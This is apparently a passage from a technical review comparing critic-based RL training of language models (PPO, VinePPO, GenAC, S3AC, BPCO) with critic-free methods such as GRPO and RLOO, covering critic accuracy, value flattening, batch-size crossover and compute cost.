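Experiments on long reasoning fit this objection. Yuan and colleagues got much better results on competition problems with the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.95 than at 1, while Ahmadian and colleagues found the opposite on chat. A strong starting policy makes a critic less necessary for short answers, but not necessarily for long ones.

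### How accurate are critics?

Another reason to drop the critic is that its predictions can be poor. *DeepSeekMath* cites this concern as a reason for GRPO. The reward usually arrives only at the last token, which may make it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured how accurately a PPO critic predicts value, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH, a set of competition-style maths problems. At each step of a solution, the policy wrote 256 independent continuations, and the paper used the share that succeeded as the true value. The critic's prediction counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value.

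The critic's accuracy started low and rose to only 65%. It often gave high values to states from which the policy almost always failed, and low values to states from which the policy almost always succeeded. Its errors also grew towards the end of the solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic memorises the early steps, which look alike across attempts, and can't generalise to the more varied later ones.

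Another test checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. For most of training, its accuracy stayed near 20%, the rate expected from random guessing. This matters because PPO relies on differences in value to decide which steps to encourage.

Explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, so it did not indicate a problem. Because each run generated 64 solutions to every training problem, the critic may have learned mainly which problems the policy usually solves.

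*VinePPO* replaces the critic's prediction with the average reward of nine extra continuations, which the policy generates from each step. These estimates fell within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. They meet this standard most easily where success or failure is nearly certain, because the nine samples then almost always agree. When the true value is exactly 0.5, they can never meet it, since the nearest possible averages, 4/9 and 5/9, are both off by 0.056. But their errors are unbiased and average out over many updates, unlike the critic's.

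*VinePPO* changed only the source of the values, and the policy improved. It reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in about two-thirds of the time PPO took with a 7-billion-parameter model, and in a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter one, even though it generated the extra text. So the experiment supports dropping the critic network, but not dropping the step-by-step values the critic is supposed to provide.

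### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, examined how the critic's predictions change within an answer. For 64 answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, they estimated the true value, which is the chance of success, at 19 points in each answer, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The true value often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's predictions barely changed and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

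As training went on, the critic's average prediction for an answer became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. This flattening removes much of the reason for having a critic, because when $\lambda = 1$, a flat prediction gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as GRPO does.

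They suggest two causes. The first is in the squared-error loss. With $\lambda$ at 1, every token in an answer has the same target, the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average prediction over $T$ tokens, then

$$\frac1T\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar v-R)^2 + \frac1T\sum_t (v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalises variation in the critic's predictions across tokens. If a correct answer has two tokens and the critic predicts 0.2 and then 0.8, the loss is 0.34, whereas predicting 0.5 both times would give 0.25.

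The penalty alone can't explain the flattening, because with enough answers the critic still minimizes its average loss by predicting the true chance of success at each point. The penalty can cause lasting flattening only if the critic has too little data or can't represent the differences between points.

The critic's training data may be insufficient partly because neighbouring states share nearly all their text, so their hidden states and gradients are almost the same. An answer of several thousand tokens contributes thousands of similar updates towards one outcome, which provide far less information than the same number of independent examples would.

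The proposed remedy, SP³O, trains the critic only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer, plus 95% for long answers. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced the error in the critic's values at the first three points by 36%, 11% and 21%. Average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for the 4-billion-parameter policy and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

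The gains show that a small change to critic training can matter a great deal, but the reason for them is less certain. Training on three randomly placed points gave 36.6%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Random placement also limits the variance penalty to three predictions, most of which would be far apart in a long answer. If the two proposed causes fully explained the gains, random placement should have produced at least part of the improvement.

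### Letting the critic reason first

Shan and colleagues attribute critics' poor predictions to the scalar head. A critic with such a head reads an unfinished answer and must output a value after a fixed number of layers, but working out whether the answer will succeed may take more consecutive steps of computation than those layers allow. They cite constructed decision problems where, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, such a critic provably can't compute the values. Writing out intermediate reasoning removes this limit, because each new token gives the network another pass through its layers.

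The proof covers worst cases, and ordinary maths solutions may not be among them, so Shan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained scalar critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, using ten random seeds per size. Larger critics were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and results varied widely between seeds.

Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC) instead keeps the language model's vocabulary layer. The critic receives the problem, the partial answer, the policy's size and its recent average success rate. It writes about 300 tokens of reasoning and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the code divides by 10. To reduce computation, the critic estimates a value once per segment of about 120 tokens instead of at every token.

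Training has three stages. First, the critic imitates reasoning written by GPT-5, which mainly teaches it a stable format. Next, with the policy frozen, it learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$1-(r-\hat v)^2,$$

where $r$ is the answer's actual reward and $\hat v$ the critic's prediction. An answer without a readable number earns 0. In the last stage, the critic and the policy train together. The critic's mean squared error was 0.299 at the start, 0.137 after imitation and 0.051 after the second stage. Skipping imitation still gave 0.056, so nearly all the accuracy can come from practice on real outcomes.

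The table shows how often each type of critic picked the best of several possible next segments.

| Candidates | Random choice | Scalar critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The generative critic is clearly better than the scalar critic, although it still fails to pick the best of eight segments two times out of three. Its squared error was 20% lower than the scalar critic's on problems like those in training, and 49% lower on GPQA's science questions. This larger advantage on unfamiliar problems should help during reinforcement learning, when the policy's answers become less like those the critic first saw.

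The effect on the policy was modest. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, GenAC scored 51.9%, compared with 50.4% for VC-PPO with a scalar critic, 50.2% for GRPO and 49.9% for RLOO. Two repeat runs of VC-PPO scored 50.9% and 51.2%, and GenAC was run only once. An iteration of GenAC takes about 2.1 times as much computation as one of PPO and 3.8 times as much as one of GRPO. Each method trained for the same number of steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether GRPO would catch up if given as much computation as GenAC.

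The scalar head also can't be the only problem, because SP³O kept it and still reduced the critic's errors. The 101-bin critic in *Start Classifying* improved predictions without writing any text. These results support the practical complaint that the standard recipe often fails to produce useful values, but they make it risky to conclude from weak PPO critics that language models can't learn them.

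### One more network to tune

Besides taking up memory, a critic needs its own settings: a starting checkpoint, a scale for the head's initial weights, a learning rate, a warm-up length and a value of $\lambda$ for its targets. Poor choices can damage the policy, and the best choices may depend on the model. In the scaling test by Shan and colleagues, the best learning rate was $10^{-5}$ for the smallest scalar critic and $10^{-6}$ for the two largest.

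Critic-free methods remove these settings but still need tuning. Kazemnejad and colleagues started their RLOO and GRPO runs with PPO's settings and had to adjust them to keep training stable. Developers also have to choose the group size and how to scale the advantages. Still, a group average is correct on average from the first step, while a new critic becomes accurate only through training. Critic-free training is therefore easier to start with, especially for a team without a tested critic recipe.

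### What a run loses without a critic

GRPO and RLOO need several answers to every prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt with a batch size of 1,024, so each batch held only 16 prompts. The policy learns from all the answers, but the same number of samples could have covered many more prompts.

Using the batch average as the baseline avoids this and can work well. On a chat benchmark, REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one answer per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 with four. But a batch average doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. If the policy solves half its problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average reward is 0.5. A correct answer to an easy problem then gets an advantage of 0.5, whereas a baseline for that problem would give it 0.1. Hu and colleagues recommend sampling a group of answers per prompt for harder tasks such as tool use.

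Larger groups also lengthen the wait for the slowest answer, a delay SAO was designed to avoid. If one answer in ten is very long, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one, as will almost all groups of 64. The delay matters most for agents, whose attempts can vary greatly in length.

When all the rewards in a group agree, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, this happens with probability

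$$p^k+(1-p)^k.$$

With eight answers per group, the answers are all correct or all wrong in under 1% of groups when $p$ is 0.5, but in 43% when it is 0.9 and 92% when it is 0.99. The rates are also 43% and 92% for problems that the policy solves 10% and 1% of the time. As training makes more problems easy, more of the generated text is wasted unless the developer keeps finding problems of suitable difficulty.

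The last drawback of dropping the critic is that every token in an answer shares one advantage. Suppose the policy has a 30% chance of solving a problem. It writes a useful step that raises the chance to 80%, then makes a mistake that lowers it to zero, and its final answer is wrong. GRPO gives the useful step and the mistake the same negative advantage, or zero if the rest of the group also fails. With $\lambda$ at 0, an accurate critic would give the useful step an advantage of 0.5 and the mistake −0.8. With $\lambda$ at 1, the useful step would get −0.3, but the mistake would still get −0.8 and the tokens after it would get zero.

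Shared credit works on average, because over many attempts a good idea appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so its probability rises. But Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a solution hardly change the chance of success, so most of each update goes to tokens that made little difference. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that scores every reasoning step and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from the steps that follow. This recovers some of the detail about which steps mattered, but it needs a trained reward model to score them.

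## When does training with a critic do better?

Most papers that compare training with and without a critic use a single batch size. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size widely across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They found that a critic helps most when each policy update uses few answers, and that GRPO often catches up as the batch grows.

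### Bias, noise and batch size

Each policy update follows an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Larger batches reduce the noise in this estimate but not its bias. Wei and colleagues consider only the direction of the estimate, because optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel out its length.

Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\hat g$ the estimate from one answer. Two quantities describe the estimate:

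$$c = \cos\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g],\, g\big), \qquad \nu = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)}{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\hat g]\rVert^2}.$$

The alignment $c$ is 1 if the estimate points in the right direction on average, and lower if a bias turns it away. The noise scale $\nu$ compares the random variation with the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of $B$ answers, the expected cosine between the batch's gradient and the true one is approximately

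$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

The square root appears because noise raises the expected squared length of the batch gradient by a factor of $1+\nu/B$ without adding anything useful on average. As the batch grows, this factor approaches 1 and the cosine approaches the alignment $c$, but more sampling cannot raise the cosine above $c$.

GRPO has an alignment of 1 if it skips the division by the group's standard deviation. A critic can lower the noise scale, but with $\lambda$ below 1 its errors also lower the alignment. In an invented example, GRPO has a noise scale of 1,000. PPO has a noise scale of 200 and an alignment of 0.8 when it relies heavily on the critic, and a noise scale of 600 and an alignment of 0.98 when it relies on the critic lightly. The table shows the expected cosines.

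| Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy reliance | PPO, light reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 256 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 65,536 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

With 16 answers, noise is the main problem and heavy reliance on the critic works best. With 4,096, the noise has mostly averaged out and the bias remains. Setting two of the cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

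$$B^* = \frac{c_P^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_P}{c_G^2 - c_P^2},$$

where $P$ stands for PPO and $G$ for GRPO. This is about 1,200 answers for heavy reliance and 9,100 for light reliance.

Longer tasks should move the crossover to larger batches, because the gradient's variance can grow in proportion to the number of actions. If quadrupling a task's length also quadrupled the noise scale under both methods, the crossover in the example would move from about 1,200 to 4,900.

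### Testing the formula on simulated control

Wei and colleagues first tested these ideas on two standard control problems. In Pendulum, the policy swings a pole up and balances it, and in HalfCheetah, it makes a simulated runner move forward. Each attempt lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, with a single reward at the end.

They varied how much training relied on the critic by using the length-adaptive $\lambda$ from SAO, written here as $1-1/(\alpha H)$, where $H$ is the number of actions. On long attempts, the actual outcome's weight in the first action's advantage is about 0.00005 for $\alpha=0.1$, 0.14 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$. SAO and S3AC use $\alpha=1.5$. VAPO's setting corresponds to $\alpha=0.05$, which relies on the critic more than any setting they tested.

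The table gives the smallest batch size at which GRPO led or tied with PPO and continued to do so at every larger size tested. "Behind" means that PPO still led at the largest batch.

| Task and number of actions | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | Led from 4 | Led from 4 | Led from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | Led from 256 | Led from 1,024 | Led from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | Led at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 | Tied at 65,536 |
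| HalfCheetah, 5 | Led from 16 | Led from 16 | Led from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | Led from 4,096 | Tied at 16,384 | Behind |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | Tied from 256 | Behind | Behind |

Longer attempts mostly delayed the crossover, and so did relying less on the critic. PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored almost the same as PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$.

The gradients also fit the formula. Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient at each saved checkpoint from about two million attempts. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ with batches of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosines at smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. As attempts lengthened from 5 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 in Pendulum.

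The critic reduced noise less consistently than it added bias. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was below GRPO's in every comparison after the start of training, but its noise scale was lower in only 66 of 90. In the other 24, PPO was more biased without being less noisy.

These policies have only a few thousand weights, and every update moves them a fixed distance along the estimated gradient. Language-model training uses AdamW and answers sampled from a slightly older version of the model, both of which weaken the link between the cosine and progress. Wei and colleagues tested the formula's predictions only on the control tasks, so the results support the explanation for language models only indirectly.

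### Results on language models

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 10,000 maths problems, using three random seeds and allowing answers of up to 4,096 tokens. For terminal tasks, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to run commands in a sandbox, using one seed and allowing up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. The table shows average test scores, which started at 20.0% for maths and 18.0% for terminal tasks.

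| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha=0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha=0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
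| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% | 38.5% |

In maths, the best PPO setting beat GRPO by 2.7 points with 4 answers per update and by 1.9 points with 16. With 1,024 and 4,096 answers, GRPO beat the PPO setting that relied heavily on the critic. GRPO also narrowly beat the $\alpha=1.5$ setting with 1,024 answers, and the other comparisons at these two sizes were ties. In terminal tasks, both PPO settings beat GRPO at 128 and 512, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

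The result at the smallest maths batch size is weak evidence for critics in general. Wei and colleagues count a lead only if it exceeds twice its standard error, and only $\alpha=0.5$ meets that threshold at this size. GRPO also used very small groups, with four answers split between two problems. If the policy solves a problem half the time, the two answers to it get equal rewards half the time and give no training signal. Some of PPO's lead may therefore come from GRPO's small groups rather than the quality of the critic's predictions.

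Using a single seed is a bigger concern for the terminal tasks, because the reported errors cover only repeated evaluations of the same trained policy. Scores on 500 held-out tasks from the training collection provide a partial check. At 512 attempts per update, PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ led GRPO by 5.9 points on the test benchmarks but by only 0.8 on the held-out tasks. PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ led by 4.6 and 5.1 points, respectively, so its advantage is more convincing.

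The policy's learning rate was the same at every batch size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) instead raises the rate with the square root of the batch size, which would mean a 32-fold increase from 4 to 4,096 answers. The comparison at each batch size is still fair in that both methods use the same rate, but the crossover might move if each method used its best rate for that batch size. The critic may also need a different batch size from the policy, since it learns to predict returns and the policy learns to choose tokens.

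### Does the critic repay its cost?

Training with a critic did better at small budgets. In terminal tasks, PPO, which uses a critic, scored 33.8% with $\alpha=0.5$ and 128 attempts per update, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours. GRPO, which has no critic, needed 512 attempts per update and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. PPO used far fewer GPU-hours because it generated only a quarter as many attempts.

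At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute. PPO's critic increased compute by 22–41% rather than doubling it, because generation accounted for about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours and a critic doesn't add to generation time.

These estimates include training the critic during reinforcement learning but exclude its pretraining, which took about 0.5 GPU-hours in maths and 50 in terminal tasks. Including pretraining raises PPO's total in terminal tasks from 91 to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's 342. The PPO runs in each setting shared one pretrained critic, but a team that needs only one run would still have to do all the pretraining.

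Pretraining the critic also uses extra answers. The maths critic was pretrained on 3,200 answers (200 batches of 16), as many as a whole PPO run with a batch of 4 uses, so PPO used twice as many answers as GRPO in that comparison. PPO still looks efficient when the pretraining answers are counted, because the best PPO run reached 43.0% with 6,400 answers, while GRPO used 12,800 to reach 43.3%.

### These critics had a head start

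Besides pretraining, the language-model critics had the help of information hidden from the policy. In maths, this was the reference answer and a worked solution. In terminal tasks, it was the grading tests and the state the machine should end up in. A developer can give the critic this information because only the policy is used after training. The baseline stays unbiased as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the token the policy is about to choose.

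Wei and colleagues tested the effect of giving the critic the reference answer in maths, with $\alpha=1.5$. By the last token, this critic explained 97% of the variation in returns, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic. The resulting policies still performed almost equally well, with scores differing by at most 0.9 points on validation problems and 0.3 on the test average for batches of 16 to 4,096. A better critic may matter more when training relies more heavily on its predictions, but the terminal runs did not include this comparison.

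Every language-model run pretrained the critic, so the results don't show how a critic without pretraining would do at any batch size. The control critics had no pretraining, but they started with a constant prediction and had a much simpler task. The closest evidence is from LiSAO, where Bai and colleagues trained the critic for only 10 steps first, and their run initially fell well behind GRPO at 128 answers per update. The formula offers an explanation, since it implies that no batch size favours a critic whose errors are large enough to increase the noise as well as lower the alignment.

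### Larger models and longer answers

Shen and colleagues used critics with much more pretraining in S3AC. They also tested larger models and longer answers, on maths, science and questions about images. With several answers per prompt, they compared S3AC with GRPO-X, a version of GRPO with several later improvements. With one answer per prompt, they compared it with REINFORCE++ and FlashREINFORCE, which both use a batch average as the baseline. The table shows the better of these two in each case.

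| Model | Answers per prompt | Best method without a critic | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 16 | 42.7 (GRPO-X) | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 1 | 40.4 (REINFORCE++) | 43.0 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 16 | 29.5 (GRPO-X) | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 1 | 30.4 (FlashREINFORCE) | 29.8 |
| Intern-S2-Preview 35B | 8 | 76.4 (GRPO-X) | 80.5 |
| Intern-S2-Preview 35B | 1 | 70.4 (REINFORCE++) | 80.9 |
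| Intern-S2 397B | 8 | 85.1 (GRPO-X) | 87.3 |

S3AC won six of the seven comparisons, and at 35 and 397 billion parameters it beat GRPO-X on every benchmark. But it also differs from the other methods in how it chooses prompts. Except at 397 billion parameters, it estimates the chance of success $\hat p$ from the critic's prediction before the first token and the policy's past results on that prompt. It then accepts the prompt with probability

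$$a = a_{\min} + (1-a_{\min})\,4\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

With $a_{\min}$ at 0.3, a prompt with a 50% chance of success is always accepted, while one with a 90% chance is accepted 55% of the time. The run therefore generates less text for prompts that are almost certain to succeed or fail.

Shen and colleagues tested prompt selection separately on the 35-billion-parameter model. With eight answers per prompt, S3AC scored 79.0 with uniformly chosen prompts and 80.5 with selection, so it kept about 2.6 points of its 4.1-point lead over GRPO-X without selection. With one answer per prompt, selection raised the score from 74.4 to 76.9. Those one-answer runs used half as many prompts per batch as the main comparison, so we can't use them to work out how much of S3AC's 10.5-point lead over REINFORCE++ came from selection. Even without selection, S3AC scored 4 points more than REINFORCE++ did in its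 main run.

The single-answer result mainly shows the value of a baseline for each prompt. Both methods without a critic improved at first and then declined. Answers became longer and more random with REINFORCE++, and shorter with FlashREINFORCE. Unlike a batch average, the critic adjusts for prompt difficulty. In long failed answers, S3AC's average advantage was close to zero on hard prompts and below −1 on easy ones. A group average also adjusts for difficulty, so the comparison with GRPO-X is a better test of whether token-level credit helps.

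The 397-billion-parameter comparison is the best controlled of these, because S3AC chose prompts uniformly and both scores come from step 1,200. At 35 billion parameters, the table reports each run's best checkpoint, chosen by the same benchmark scores. At both sizes, GRPO-X also controlled entropy with a method that S3AC did not use, so the critic was not the only difference. None of the comparisons measures how much results vary between training seeds. Consistent gains across benchmarks don't make up for this, because all the scores for a method come from the same training run.

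S3AC also took 27–40% more time per policy update than GRPO-X. Wei and colleagues estimated a similar percentage of extra compute for large batches, though in GPU-hours rather than time. Shen and colleagues compared the methods over the same range of updates, so GRPO-X could have completed more updates in the time S3AC took.

Pretraining a critic also requires many answers. Pretraining one for the 397-billion-parameter model used 1.85 million, more than the roughly 1.2 million that the model's training run generated for its policy updates.

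In the maths experiments of Wei and colleagues, GRPO caught up with critic-based training at 1,024 answers per policy update. The 397-billion-parameter run also used 1,024 answers per update, but training with a critic still did better. Longer answers may be part of the reason. They could be up to 62,000 tokens long instead of 4,096, and GRPO should need more answers per update to catch up on longer tasks. The models and the critics' pretraining also differed.

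### A better critic recipe can reverse the result

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (BPCO) also compares its critic method with group-based training, and with a more ordinary critic method. The group-based method is Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. Qi and colleagues trained all three methods on the same number of answers. Dr. GRPO used 16 answers per prompt, while both critic methods used one and trained the critic for 15 iterations first.

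All three methods also used the same policy objective, DPPO, which limits the change in a token's probability rather than the ratio between its new and old probabilities. In a small preliminary test, training collapsed with ordinary PPO clipping, even with $\lambda$ at 1, but was stable with DPPO. This suggests that some failures of PPO come from the policy update rather than the critic.

The ordinary critic already had targets based on the actual outcome and a $\lambda$ that adapted to answer length. The only changes in BPCO were to keep the critic's predictions within the possible range of rewards and to stop normalising advantages over each batch.

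Normalising advantages over the batch has a similar drawback to dividing them by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does. When the policy has almost mastered its training problems, the advantages should be small and the updates should shrink, but normalisation makes the advantages large again, including any noise in them. In the preliminary test, removing normalisation left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on AIME 2025.

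| Policy and task | BPCO compared with Dr. GRPO | Ordinary critic compared with BPCO |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, maths | Better | Worse |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, maths | Better | Worse: stopped improving on AIME after about 100 steps |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, maths | Similar | Worse |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, open-ended prompts | Faster, with a similar final reward | Slower, with a slightly lower final reward |

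In the last task, a second language model scored each answer against a list of criteria written for that prompt. The result suggests that the recipe can also work with rewards other than those for correct answers.

Qi and colleagues present these comparisons mostly as training curves, so the size of BPCO's advantage is hard to judge. They also matched the number of answers without counting the critic's memory or computation. The contrast between the two critics is the most useful result, because someone who tested only the ordinary critic could have concluded that the Qwen3-30B-A3B policy was better off without a critic. Wei and colleagues normalised advantages over each batch in their PPO runs, so a better recipe might have kept PPO ahead at larger batch sizes.

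Showing the critic the reference answer helped on a set of about 40,000 maths problems. On the small preliminary set, it sped up training but made AIME accuracy peak earlier, a sign of overfitting. On open-ended prompts, showing the critic the scoring criteria improved its predictions but not the policy. Wei and colleagues likewise found in maths that a more accurate critic doesn't always produce a better policy.

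### Comparing the studies

The table adds three comparisons from earlier sections. "Answers per update" counts the answers in one step of the policy's optimiser.

| Study | Critic starts from | Critic training before use | Task length | Answers per update | Result against training without a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, maths | Policy's checkpoint | 3,200 answers | Up to 4,096 tokens | 4 to 4,096 | Ahead at small batches, level or behind at 1,024 and above |
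| Wei and colleagues, terminal | Policy's checkpoint | 16,000 attempts | Up to 65,536 tokens | 128 to 2,048 | Ahead at 128 and 512, level at 2,048 |
| Shen and colleagues, 35B | Language model with a new head | At least 327,680 answers | Up to 50,000 tokens | 512 or 1,024 | Ahead by 4.1 points with groups, 10.5 without |
| Shen and colleagues, 397B | Language model with a new head | 1.85 million answers | Up to 62,000 tokens | 1,024 | Ahead by 2.2 points |
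| Qi and colleagues | Policy's checkpoint in the open-ended task | 15 iterations | Up to 24,000 tokens in maths | Same for all methods | Ahead or level |
| Yuan and colleagues | Reward model | Until its predictions levelled off | Long maths answers | – | Ahead on AIME, about level on GPQA |
| Hou and colleagues | SFT checkpoint for maths | Large pretraining set and 10 steps | Up to 128,000 tokens | 128 | Ahead after about 400 steps |
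| Bai and colleagues, LiSAO | Policy's checkpoint | 1,280 answers | Up to 32,768 tokens | 128 | Well behind early, about level by the end |

Critics succeeded whether they started from a reward model or from the policy's checkpoint, so the choice of starting checkpoint can't explain the results. The amount of warm-up explains them better. LiSAO had the least critic training and was the only method in the table with a large early deficit. But 3,200 answers were enough to warm up the maths critic of Wei and colleagues, which had shorter answers to assess and could see the solutions. The amount of warm-up a critic needs therefore depends on the task and the information it receives.

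Most of the favourable results come from papers that propose a new way to train with a critic, whose authors have more reason to tune their own method than the one they compare it with. Wei and colleagues, who were not proposing a method, found little or no advantage from a critic at their largest language-model batches. The other results don't necessarily contradict this, because Shen and colleagues used at most 1,024 answers per update and Hou and colleagues used 128, both below the 2,048 at which GRPO caught up on long terminal tasks.
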